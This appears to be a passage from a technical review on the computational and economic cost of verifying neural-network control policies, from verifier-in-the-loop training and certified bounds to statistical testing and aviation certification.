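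| System and specification | Hidden layers | Trainify: training | Trainify: check | Ordinary training | Verisig check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car reaches a hilltop | 2 × 16 | 306 s | 27 s | 297 s | 46 s |
| Car reaches a hilltop | 2 × 200 | 453 s | 29 s | 441 s | 3,709 s |
| Pendulum stays within 90 degrees | 3 × 128 | 771 s | 1.2 s | 501 s | Not supported |
| Cart-pole stays up | 3 × 64 | 135 s | 3,266 s | 101 s | Not supported |
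| Cart with a rotating weight stays in bounds | 3 × 100 | 402 s | 1,132 s | 217 s | 1,271 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight stays in bounds | 3 × 200 | 495 s | 1,242 s | 239 s | 6,829 s |

Trainify's verification time hardly depends on the size of the network, because the verifier only runs it. Doubling the width of the layers for the rotating weight increased Trainify's verification time by 10 percent and Verisig's more than fivefold. The number of boxes affects Trainify's time much more. For the cart-pole, which has four state variables, verification took 24 times as long as training.

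Jin and colleagues describe the extra training time as slight. It was slight for the car, at about 3 percent, but training for the rotating weight took about twice as long as usual. Whether the method saves time overall depends on the number of rounds. With the larger network, one round takes 1,737 seconds, while ordinary training plus one Verisig check takes 7,068 seconds, so Trainify is faster if it finishes within four rounds. For the car with the small network, it is faster only if it succeeds in the first round.

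For the ordinary policies, Verisig proved 8 of 16 properties, could not decide 2, and did not support the other 6. Simulations showed that some of the unproved policies failed. Trainify proved all 16 properties, and Jin and colleagues report that its policies earned rewards comparable to or higher than those of the ordinary ones.

*Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) also puts a verifier inside the training loop and tests its method on the same six systems. The method needed fewer simulated steps than Trainify on most tasks, but it took longer overall than ordinary training because it also had to verify and interpret the network.

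### A linear stand-in for the network

Trainify needs the equations of motion. Wang and Zhu's *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* presents VELM, a method for systems whose equations are unknown. VELM records how the system moves and searches for formulas built from arithmetic, sines and cosines that fit the data. It adds an error margin wide enough to cover every recorded movement. SAC then trains a neural network policy on this learned model.

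VELM does not try to verify the network. It fits a simpler policy that behaves similarly,

$$u_t=K_t\,x_t+b_t,$$

with a separate matrix K and vector b for each time step. Each step is linear in the state, so reachable sets are much easier to compute than for a network. The fitting process minimises the difference between the two policies' actions plus a penalty for the worst violation in the reachable set. The reachability tool, Flow*, cannot provide gradients. VELM therefore changes the coefficients slightly in random directions, runs the tool again for each change, and estimates from the results how to reduce the violation.

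The network still controls the system most of the time, but the verified linear policy takes over if the network's next action could move the system outside the verified sets. The proof therefore covers the network only when it runs with this backup.

| Task | Learning the model | Training the network | Building the shield | Total divided by network training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with an obstacle beside its path | 19 s | 657 s | 33 s | 1.08 |
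| Pendulum | 6 s | 184 s | 17 s | 1.13 |
| Robot with an obstacle in its path | 48 s | 662 s | 437 s | 1.73 |
| Car following another | 490 s | 616 s | 57 s | 1.89 |
| Cart-pole rewarded for approaching its limits | 13 s | 302 s | 385 s | 2.32 |
| Molecular network with seven variables | 48 s | 302 s | 808 s | 3.83 |

Wang and Zhu do not say what hardware they used. The last column is close to an overhead ratio, but its denominator is the time to train a network on VELM's learned model, whereas ordinary SAC would train on the real system. The column also leaves out the shield's computation during use.

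The shield took longest to build on tasks where a small error could make the system unsafe. Moving the obstacle from beside the robot's path into it made building the shield 13 times slower but hardly changed the neural network's training time. In the molecular network task, the system starts close to the unsafe region. This was also the only one of ten tasks where VELM earned clearly less reward than SAC. Its shield replaced 49 percent of the neural network's actions on this task, compared with 1 to 26 percent on the others.

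The guarantee depends on the learned model. If the real system leaves the predicted range with probability δ at each step, the chance of staying safe for t steps is at least (1 − δ)^t. With δ at one in a thousand, this lower bound is only 82 percent for 200 steps. The first policy explores without a shield because there is no model yet. After that, VELM had almost no violations, and 99.7 percent fewer unsafe steps than an earlier method that linearises a neural network model. Wang and Zhu also tried a method that uses neural networks for both the model and a barrier certificate, but it completed only about ten training runs of the task in a day.

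### Putting the bound into the loss

VELM has to estimate gradients by trial because its verifier does not supply them. *Certified training* avoids this by using bounds that the training program can differentiate. A typical loss is

$$L(\theta)=-J(\theta)+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;B(\theta)-c\big).$$

The training objective combines the average reward, J, with a penalty based on B, the verifier's upper bound on the output for a whole box of states. The coefficient λ sets how much the bound matters compared with the reward. Once B falls to the specification's limit, c, or below, the penalty disappears and the specification holds throughout the box. Until then, the penalty's gradient gives the change in each of the policy's weights that would lower B.

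The simplest bounds describe each layer's inputs by a centre z and a half-width r. For a layer with weights W and offsets b, the outputs have

$$z'=Wz+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r.$$

Interval bound propagation uses two matrix multiplications per layer instead of one, so evaluating the network takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary pass. Linear bounds are tighter but need more passes through the network. Bounding many time steps together takes far more computation, because the program has to store and differentiate through the whole sequence of steps.

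Training against loose bounds can also produce the wrong behaviour. Suppose the state x is between −1 and 1, the policy is u = −ax with a between 0 and 1, and the next state is x + u. If the verifier bounds x and u separately, its bound on the size of the next state is 1 + a. Minimising this bound reduces a to zero, so the policy does nothing. If the verifier substitutes the policy into the equation, it gets the exact bound, 1 − a. Minimising that bound raises a to 1, and the policy brings the state to zero in one step. With the loose bound, the reward term in the training objective would discourage a policy that does nothing, but it would conflict with the term that minimises the bound.

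When the bounds are good, later checks can be much faster. The pendulum policy in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* took less time to verify than its predecessor, even though its certified region was more than twice as large.

### Extending the proof a few steps at a time

*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) uses differentiable bounds to train policies that are provably safe for a fixed number of steps. The method starts from a policy trained with an existing safe reinforcement learning algorithm, so C_search includes all the computation used in that training. The loss combines the reward, the violations seen in simulation, and the bound on the reachable set.

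Learning to pass verification over a long horizon from the start would be too hard, so training follows a *curriculum*. The policy first learns to pass for a few steps, and the number of steps then increases. A change that helps at step 20 can break the proof at step 5, so the program keeps a list of states that violated the specification, or nearly did, at any earlier stage and continues to train on them.

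To save computation, the program divides the horizon into blocks of several steps. It computes the reachable set at the end of one block and uses it as the starting set for the next. Only the last block needs gradients, so memory use does not grow with the horizon. The table gives the time for 20 training epochs on one region of starting states, using a 12-core AMD Ryzen 9 5900X processor and an RTX 3090 GPU.

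| System | Steps bounded | With blocks | Without blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 5 | 9.4 s | 9.6 s |
| Lane following | 20 | 24.8 s | 185.5 s |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 5 | 8.4 s | 8.8 s |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 20 | 19.6 s | 152.1 s |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 5 | 31.0 s | 30.9 s |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 8 | 49.9 s | 403.6 s |

For the three-dimensional quadrotor, going from 5 to 8 steps multiplied training time by 13 without blocks and by 1.6 with them. The table has no times for ordinary training, so it doesn't show how much time certified training adds to each update.

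Some starting states may still not be proved safe after the curriculum. Wu and colleagues group these states by the kind of violation and train a separate copy of the policy for each group. At run time, the system looks up its starting state once and uses the matching policy. This helped most with the three-dimensional quadrotor, where a single policy was provably safe from 74.7 percent of the starting region and several policies together covered all of it.

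They compared their results with five safe reinforcement learning methods that do not train for verification.

| System | State variables | Steps proved from every start | Best of the five | Share of starts the five could prove for the longer horizon | Reward | Best reward of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 88.5–99.8% | 214 | 383 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 72.0–82.6% | 401 | 393 |
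| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 0–60.4% | 401 | 411 |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 0–57.1% | 364 | 374 |
| Three-dimensional quadrotor | 12 | 15 | 4 | 0–41.1% | 122 | 145 |

A small group of difficult starting states can limit how long a policy is provably safe. In lane following, one of the five methods produced a policy that was provably safe for 80 steps from 99.8 percent of the starting region but for only 7 steps from the whole region.

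Training for a proof reduced the reward by 2 to 3 percent for the planar quadrotor, 16 percent for the three-dimensional quadrotor, and 44 percent for lane following. The largest loss came where ordinary training had left the least to fix, since all five other lane-following policies already stayed safe from at least 99.9 percent of sampled starts. For avoiding vehicles, the other policies were unsafe from about 6 to 12 percent of starts, and the policy trained for a proof was safer and received slightly more reward.

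The proofs cover only short periods of real time. The quadrotors act every 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps last one second and 15 steps last 0.3 seconds, while an episode has 500 steps. Wu and colleagues tested 10 million starting states for each system and found no violation over the full episode, but this is not a proof. The proofs also apply to approximate equations of motion, given by small ReLU networks with two layers of 6 to 16 neurons each.

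### Approximate verification as a penalty

Running an exact verifier during training can be too slow. When Rudin and colleagues trained four-legged robots with PPO, each round took about 0.8 seconds. Adding a four-second check to every round would make training take six times as long, and many checks take much longer than that.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) replaces the exact check with sampling. The engineer writes properties such as "if an obstacle is close on the left, do not turn left". When the system enters a region covered by one of these properties, the program draws random states from the region and runs the policy network on each. The estimated *violation* is the share of sampled states that lead to an unsafe action, so 40 out of 1,000 gives a violation of 0.04.

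*Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) subtracts a penalty based on this value from the reward. An ordinary penalty depends only on whether the current action caused a collision, while the violation also reflects what the policy would do in similar states, including ones it has not visited. The method also collects new properties during training from the states around each collision, so the engineer does not have to anticipate every danger.

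The extra computation depends on how often the program samples. One estimate with 1,000 states would add about 1 percent to the network evaluations in a batch of 98,304 steps. If 1 percent of those steps each triggered an estimate, the total number of evaluations would be about eleven times what it is without sampling. These evaluations are still simple runs of the network, which a GPU can process together.

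Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues developed the approach further in *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (*ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology*, 2025). They compute the violation with a sampling method that has probabilistic guarantees. On standard benchmarks and robot navigation tasks, policies trained with this signal encountered fewer unsafe states and performed better than existing methods.

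This method guarantees only the accuracy of the estimated violation, so a small share of unsafe states can remain. The guarantee covers the action the network chooses in a region, not the states the closed-loop system reaches over time. Each estimate also applies only to the policy at one point in training, and the next update changes the weights. An engineer who needs a formal proof still has to run a sound verifier on the finished policy. The training may make that proof more likely to succeed by removing real violations, but it does not directly reduce the number of undecided neurons or tighten the verifier's bounds.

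## Guarantees obtained by sampling

An engineer who cannot prove that a policy always meets its specification can instead bound the policy's probability of failure by counting failures in random runs. Lin and Bansal did this for regions that a neural network had marked as safe. Sampling usually takes far less computation than a proof, but it does not rule out failure.

### How many clean runs are enough

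Suppose that each run starts from a random state, meets random disturbances, and is independent of the others. If the policy fails with an unknown probability p, the chance of N runs without a failure is (1 − p)^N. If p is greater than ε, then

$$(1-p)^N<(1-\varepsilon)^N\le e^{-\varepsilon N}.$$

The right-hand side is at most δ when

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

If that many runs all succeed, the engineer can state with confidence 1 − δ that the policy fails with probability at most ε. The confidence describes the test, in that a policy with a failure probability above ε would pass with probability at most δ. For 95 percent confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3.

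| Upper bound on failure probability | Clean runs | Steps, at 1,000 per run | Relative to 147 million training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 3 million | 2 percent |
| 10^-6 | 3 million | 3 billion | 20 times |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 3 trillion | 20,000 times |

The last column compares each test with the training of Rudin and colleagues' four-legged robot. At the speed of that training, the three tests would take about half a minute, 7 hours and 9 months. They would actually run somewhat faster because testing needs no gradient updates. The last row requires three times the trillion steps used to train GIGAFLOW's driving policy.

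Higher confidence adds little computation, because N depends on the logarithm of δ. Going from 95 to 99.99999 percent confidence multiplies the number of runs by 5.4, while making ε ten times smaller multiplies it by ten. The test can still give a bound after a failure, provided that the engineer fixed the number of runs in advance. With one failure, a bound of 10^-3 at 95 percent confidence takes about 4,700 runs instead of 3,000.

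The formula also applies to the tests by Wu and colleagues, who found no violation from 10 million starts per system. If those starts were independent random draws, the probability of a violation is below 3 in 10 million, with 95 percent confidence.

### Estimating the failure rate

A policy that fails now and then needs an estimate of how often. If p̂ is the share of N runs that fail, Hoeffding's inequality gives

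$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough. For ε = 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, this is ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, work out the same case with the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, and need at most 9,701.

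Because ε is squared, halving it quadruples the number of runs required. Hoeffding's inequality requires 1.8 million runs to estimate p to within 0.001, whereas 3,000 runs without a failure are enough to show that p is below 0.001. For an average reward, the number of runs also grows with the square of the range of possible rewards, as in the version of the inequality that *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) applies to neural policies.

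*Statistical model checking* estimates a property of a model from random simulations instead of exploring all the model's states. Budde and colleagues found ten tools that would run until they reached a requested precision, but only two used a sound method by default. Several stop as soon as the confidence interval looks narrow enough, which makes errors more likely because a chance run of similar results can narrow the interval too early.

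The standard confidence interval based on the normal distribution is a poor choice for rare failures. Its width is proportional to the square root of p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the observed failure rate, so the width is zero if no run fails. After 100 runs without a failure, the interval contains only zero, although a policy that fails 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of producing the same result.

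### Why the size of the system drops out

Each run produces one result, pass or fail. The formulas use only the number of runs and the number of failures, so they are the same for a pendulum and a humanoid, and for ten neurons and ten million. The cost of the check is roughly

$$C_{\text{check}}\approx N\,H\,(c_{\text{sim}}+c_{\text{net}}),$$

where H is the number of steps in a run, and the other two terms are the computation for simulating a step and evaluating the policy. A larger system raises the cost of each step but leaves N unchanged. Esposito, Leva and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees*, designed a controller with a statistical guarantee for a model with 1,276 equations and 152 continuous state variables. It took a few hours on an ordinary workstation. A grid with only two cells per variable would have had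 about 6 × 10^45 cells.

For a very small system, however, a proof can take less computation than a tight statistical bound. Three billion pendulum steps would take about 70 minutes at the speed of the PPO training described earlier. α,β-CROWN took 3.6 seconds to check a pendulum certificate that covers all future time, after 51 minutes of training to find the certificate. For the 12-variable quadrotor, α,β-CROWN produced no proof, while the sampling test would still need 3 million runs.

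Rare failures still take many test runs to detect, because most test records don't include one. A policy that fails on average once in a million runs has a 90 percent chance of completing 100,000 runs without a failure, so a clean record of that length barely distinguishes it from a policy that never fails.

### What the bound leaves open

A statistical bound applies only to the distribution of starts and disturbances used in the test, and only to runs of the length tested. The pendulum policy that fails only in a pocket covering one part in 57,600 of its region would pass a test of 3,000 random starts about 95 percent of the time, and the resulting bound, a failure probability of at most 10^-3, would be true. But an opponent who could choose the starting state could topple the rod every time, which a proof over all states would rule out. The policy would also fail on one start in ten if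 normal use put the machine in that pocket that often.

Testing several policies and keeping one that passes weakens the confidence. Suppose an engineer tests 20 policies, each of which fails slightly more often than ε, with separate runs for each at 95 percent confidence. The chance that at least one passes is up to 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. Dividing δ by the number of policies, m, corrects this:

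$$N\ge\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For 20 policies and ε = 10^-3, N rises from 3,000 to 6,000. The correction also works if all 20 policies are tested on the same random starts, as long as the engineer chose the policies before looking at the results. A policy trained on those starts needs to be tested on new ones.

### Reusing the data from a safe policy

Even a small update to a tested policy changes the distribution of its runs, so the old bound no longer applies. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) gives a way to bound the new policy's risk before that policy has run. This could be useful on a real robot, where test runs may cause damage.

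Their method starts from a *base policy* that chooses its actions at random, with a failure probability of at most ε_base. The new policy may make any action at most α times as likely as the base policy does, in every state. The probability of a particular run is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, its actions and the system's responses. Only the action probabilities change, so a run of T steps becomes at most α^T times as likely. Adding up all the runs that fail gives

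$$\varepsilon_{\text{task}}\le\varepsilon_{\text{base}}\,\alpha^{T}.$$

The bound does not include the system's equations, so the method is model-free. To stay within the limit, the program replaces the new policy's action distribution at each step with the closest permitted one, which takes milliseconds on a desktop computer.

The factor α^T makes the bound very loose for long runs. In a talk on the method, Cloete and colleagues give an example with ε_base = 0.00017, an acceptable risk of 0.01 and 10 steps, which allows α = 1.5. With 1,000 steps, α could be at most 1.004, so the new policy would have to be almost identical to the base policy.

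They tested the method on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without entering a hazard. To shorten the runs to at most 21 steps, they let the policy act only a tenth as often as usual. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave ε_base = 0.009 with 99.99999 percent confidence. With no failures, ε_base would have been 0.0016, so the formula implies that the base policy failed roughly 45 times. At about 14 steps per run, the test took around 140,000 steps, slightly more than the 130,000 used to train both policies.

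| Limit α | Guaranteed risk | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 0.009 | 14.0 |
| 1.12 | 0.1 | 13.7 |
| 1.25 | About 1 | Not given |
| 100 | None | 12.0 |

Accepting an eleven-fold increase in the guaranteed risk made the robot only 2 percent faster. The true risk was much lower than the guarantee. When Cloete and colleagues tested the new policies directly, with 1,000 runs each, the upper bound on risk stayed near 0.025 even at α = 100. These policies were trained with the limit in place. A policy trained without regard to the hazard, and restricted only afterwards, failed much more often at α = 100. Where test runs are harmless, testing the new policy directly gives a better bound with less computation.

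### Searching for a policy that passes

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) puts the test inside the training loop. The program trains a policy on a small set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. It then tests the policy on new random scenarios, adds any failures to the training set, and trains again. The loop resembles the counterexample-guided search for certificates, but uses random tests instead of a verifier.

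Training uses an *evolution strategy*, which simulates many copies of the network, each with small random changes to the weights, and then moves the weights towards the changes that worked best. A policy passes if, with 99 percent confidence, at most 1 percent of scenarios lead to a safety violation or a reward below a stated minimum.

| Simulated robot | SMC-ES on up to 1,000 processor cores | Estimated time on one core | Ordinary training on one GPU |
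|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16.6 hours | 10,911 hours | 5 to 20 hours |
| Ant | 8.7 hours | 5,754 hours | 4 to 18 hours |
| Walker2D | 8.1 hours | 3,205 hours | 4 to 18 hours |
| Hopper | 7.5 hours | 2,891 hours | 4 to 18 hours |

The ordinary times come from an earlier paper and cover several algorithms on a Titan X, a much older GPU. Processor cores and GPUs are hard to compare, but the elapsed times in the second column clearly understate the computation used. Adding cores also has diminishing returns. On a lighter task, going from 128 to 1,024 cores cut the time from 4.05 hours to 1.02 but doubled the total core-hours.

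Most of this computation comes from the evolution strategy rather than the test. Curcio and colleagues acknowledge that evolution strategies use more total resources than ordinary reinforcement learning. They also ran the safety part of their test on 25 published policies from ordinary training, and six passed. For those six, the guarantee required only the test runs, so the overhead ratio would be barely above 1. The other 19, including all four humanoid policies, would need more training or a weaker bound.

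The program tests a new policy in every round with the same δ, which raises the problem of repeated testing. This matters little here because each policy that passed had well over 1,000 clean runs, while the formula requires only 461 for these settings. A policy that fails more than 1 percent of the time would complete 1,000 runs without a failure less than once in 20,000 attempts.

The paper's test supports the claim that the humanoid falls in at most 1 percent of randomly drawn scenarios. This is weaker than the paper's own claims that its policies are formally verified and that the humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state.

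Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) later applied the method to real machines in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*. They started from a small region certified as safe using a linear model and a Lyapunov function, and enlarged it each time the policy passed the test. The final regions were 6 times as large as the certified ones for a cart-pole and 224 times for a quadrotor. The larger regions have a weaker guarantee, since up to 1 percent of scenarios within them may fail.

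In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) used the same approach to train very small networks, with two hidden layers of 2 to 32 neurons. Finding a policy that passed the test took 1 to 4 hours for the cart-pole and sometimes more than 10 hours for the quadrotor, on up to 1,000 cores. Ordinary training took about 3 hours on a single core, but none of the 20 quadrotor policies it produced passed.

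Some of Cao and colleagues' quadrotor policies add a neural network's correction to a classical linear controller. All ten of these policies passed in simulation, but those flown on a real quadrotor crashed at both 50 and 100 actions a second. Policies without the linear controller completed the flight. The researchers attribute the crashes to the linear controller, which relied on an approximate model of the drone. The simulated test included random noise in the sensors and motors, but not a consistent error in the model. More runs in the same simulator would have tightened the bound without revealing the problem.

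### Making rare failures common

Ordinary sampling spends nearly all its runs on situations where nothing goes wrong. At a failure probability near 10^-9, it may need billions of runs, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out. *Importance sampling* reduces this number by drawing scenarios from a different distribution q, under which failures are more common, and correcting for the change:

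$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf 1[x_i\text{ fails}].$$

Here p(x) is the probability density of scenario x in normal use, and the last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If q makes a failure 1,000 times as likely as in normal use, each such failure has a weight of 1/1,000.

Suppose a drone crashes only if a gust is more than five standard deviations above average, and gusts follow a normal distribution. The probability of a crash is then about 2.9 in 10 million. Estimating it with a standard error of 10 percent takes about 350 million ordinary runs. If the simulation instead draws gusts from a normal distribution centred at five standard deviations, half the runs end in a crash, and about 570 runs give the same accuracy. This calculation reduces the number of runs by a factor of roughly 600,000, but it assumes that the engineer already knows which gusts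 cause crashes.

If an equally strong gust from the opposite direction also causes a crash, the altered program will almost never draw such a gust. It will then report half the true probability, and nothing in the results will show the mistake. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) finds that q often has to cover several kinds of failure. A program can try to learn q from examples, but according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), it has to find many failures first, which adds to the computation.

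*Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) reviews importance sampling and *subset simulation*, which estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. A probability of one in a million can be the product of six conditional probabilities of one in ten, such as the chance that a drone that has come within 2 metres of a wall also comes within 1 metre. With 1,000 runs per stage, the estimate takes about 6,000 runs, but runs within a stage are usually not independent, which makes the estimate less accurate. The method works well only if near misses lead towards the real failures, and a software fault that crashes the drone in open air would not be preceded by near misses.

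## When the extra cost is judged worth paying

A proof is worth paying for if the losses it prevents exceed its cost. The overhead ratio measures only computation, but the decision also depends on engineers' time, the number of machines that run the policy, how often engineers retrain it, and any performance lost to make a proof possible.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a company pays F once to build a model and write the specification. It then pays G for each new version of the policy, because every retrained network needs a new proof. It releases m versions, and its machines run for H hours in total. The proof prevents q failures per hour, and each failure would have cost D. The verified policy also costs g more per hour to operate, because it works more slowly or needs run-time checks. The net benefit is

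$$B=H\,(qD-g)-F-mG,$$

and the company breaks even when

$$q=\frac{F+mG}{HD}+\frac{g}{D}.$$

Here q includes only the failures that the proof would have ruled out. If a drone crashes once in 10,000 hours, but four in five crashes have causes outside the model, such as broken motors, q is one in 50,000.

A hypothetical company runs 1,000 delivery drones that each fly 2,000 hours over two years, and each crash costs it £20,000. If verification prevents one crash per 50,000 flight hours, it prevents 40 crashes and saves £800,000. The model and specification cost £400,000, mostly in wages. The company releases a new policy every two months, 12 in all, and verifying each one takes £9,600 of engineers' time and 200 extra GPU-hours at £2 an hour. If ordinary training takes 4 GPU-hours, the overhead ratio is 51. Verification costs £520,000 in total, so the company gains £280,000.

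| Change to one assumption | Net benefit |
|---|---|
| None | £280,000 |
| Ten times as much extra computation | £237,000 |
| A tenth of the labour cost | £744,000 |
| A new version every week | −£640,000 |
| 100 drones instead of 1,000 | −£440,000 |
| One preventable crash per 500,000 hours | −£440,000 |
| The verified policy earns 20p less per flight hour | −£120,000 |
| Each crash costs £1 million | £39.5 million |

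Computation makes up less than 1 percent of the cost, so even an overhead ratio of 501 would not change the decision, but a small loss of performance would. Wu and colleagues' planar quadrotor lost about 2 percent of its performance when they trained its controller to be formally verifiable, which would be 20p an hour for a drone that earns £10 an hour.

Whether the extra cost is worth paying depends most on the assumed rate of preventable crashes, q. The company knows the size of its fleet and can estimate the cost of a crash, but before the drones have flown much, its estimate of q could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

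Simulation can narrow this down. The break-even rate in the example is one preventable crash per 77,000 hours. If the policy flies 230,000 simulated hours without a crash, the company can be 95 percent confident that the true rate in the simulator is below the break-even rate. With 50 actions a second and the simulation speed of Rudin and colleagues' four-legged robots, the test takes about 94 hours on one GPU and costs less than £200. If the policy passes, the proof probably would not pay for itself, because it prevents only failures that can happen in the model, and a simulator built on the same model can show those too. A proof is more useful where an opponent can choose the conditions, or where a failure does so much damage that even a rate too low to measure matters.

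The calculation also assumes that the company finds a proof. If it spends the whole £520,000 either way, it needs at least a 65 percent chance of success to break even. That chance may be hard to reach, even with more money. Li and colleagues never found a proof for their 12-variable quadrotor, and more computing time would not necessarily have produced one.

### What aviation asks for

Aircraft manufacturers share this decision with regulators, because much of the loss from a crash falls on passengers and people on the ground. For large airliners, regulators commonly expect a failure that could destroy the aircraft to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Testing for that rate would require about 3 billion simulated hours without a failure. At the speed and price assumed above, this would take 140 years on one GPU and cost about £2.4 million. A manufacturer could spread the work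 over many GPUs, but it would have almost no real events to check the simulator against.

Regulators therefore also look at how developers built and checked the software. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) explains that the usual evidence means little for a neural network. One standard measure is whether the tests have run every part of the program, but a few inputs achieve that for a network because every input passes through the same code. Engineers must also be able to trace each part of the program back to a purpose, and individual weights have none. Developers have to show in some other way that training has introduced no unintended behaviour.

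The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examined whether proofs could supply this evidence. It worked with the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, on the ForMuLA project (*Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance*), which reported in April 2023. The test case was a deep network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground.

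The project used formal methods to check three properties of the network. Stability means that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the estimate. Robustness concerns inputs near the limits of the conditions the network was designed for. Monotonicity means, roughly, that increasing signs of wear should not lengthen the estimated life. The project used statistical methods to check the quality of the data. EASA's summary gives no computing times or labour costs, but it concludes that the tools need to scale better before developers can use them widely.

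Such a proof can leave much to testing. In a related paper, *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) verified a network for the same purpose. They could not efficiently prove a requirement for every input, so they proved local versions of it around the points in their test data. To cover more cases, they combined sound bounds with simulations that searched for counterexamples. They left for future work how much can go wrong between the test points.

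Collins has also developed a method that covers the whole input space, which it presents in a talk hosted by the engineering software company MathWorks. The method divides the space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold in each one. It is meant for networks that have few inputs and approximate a known function. A reinforcement learning policy usually has no known function to compare with, so this method could not show that the policy's actions are right.

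Cofer proposes to begin certification with two kinds of network and to leave the rest for later.

| Network | Worst effect of a failure | Evidence proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Any network, treated as a black box | Minor | Tests against the requirements, with a description of the operating conditions, data and architecture |
| Small, with a few numerical inputs that have known limits | Up to the most severe category | A controlled learning process, and a case against unintended behaviour based on proof, other mathematics or extremely dense data |
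| Large, such as one that interprets camera images | Severe | Not yet possible |

A proof has a clear role only in the middle row, and even there it is one of three options. Cofer also notes that simple tasks do not really need a neural network, because other methods exist. Developers use one to save memory or computing time, as with ACAS Xu. Networks help most with perception, where they are also hardest to verify, so the aviation industry can most easily obtain proofs for the tasks that benefit least from learning.

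Verification can still find faults that matter. Cofer describes how the verifier Marabou was used to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network. It confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. In a separate demonstration, the engineers ran the network unproved beside a conventional backup planner. A monitor predicted the path each planner would produce and could switch to the backup. The engineers also tried this arrangement with a deliberately defective network.

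EASA has since moved from studies towards rules. ForMuLA served as an input to MLEAP, a research project EASA launched in May 2022. MLEAP's three test cases were transcribing air traffic control speech, inspecting parts with cameras, and using ACAS Xu to avoid collisions between drones. EASA's description shows that only collision avoidance involves control. An EASA concept paper gives 283 pages of guidance for two levels of machine learning. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, Level 1 covers AI that assists people and Level 2 covers AI that works with them as a team. Neither level covers fully autonomous flight.

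EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07, in line with the European Union's AI Act. The agency expects them to maintain the current level of safety while allowing more innovation. It planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards such requirements. The US regulator is instead learning from individual applications before it writes broad standards.

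None of this shows how much computation it takes to prove a flight controller safe. The bearing network does not operate in a closed loop, since its estimate does not affect how the bearing wears, and an error is far less serious on the ground than in the air.

### The argument that guarantees can be competitive

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, started the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to show that guarantees could make economic sense well beyond aviation. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document by programme director David Dalrymple, lists three claims that the programme would challenge: that nobody can formally specify real-world safety, that training a system that provably meets such a specification "wouldn't be economically competitive", and that companies would use mainstream AI anyway.

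Dalrymple proposed a demanding test of the second claim. Researchers would train a controller for a complex and important system, at first in simulation, and prove limits on its probability of causing harm. The controller would also have to outperform controllers without a proof and cope better with disruptions. Many of the verified policies described earlier would fail this test because they earn less reward than unverified ones.

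When nobody would use an unverified policy, the alternative to a verified controller is the existing system. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, Dalrymple gave the example of balancing supply and demand on the electricity grid, which cost about £3 billion a year, up from about half a billion ten years before. AI could reduce this cost by deciding when to store and release energy, but he thinks people are right not to trust unverified AI with such decisions. The benefit of the proof therefore includes everything the new controller saves, as well as any accidents the proof prevents. A 1 percent saving would be worth £30 million a year, which would pay for a great deal of verification.

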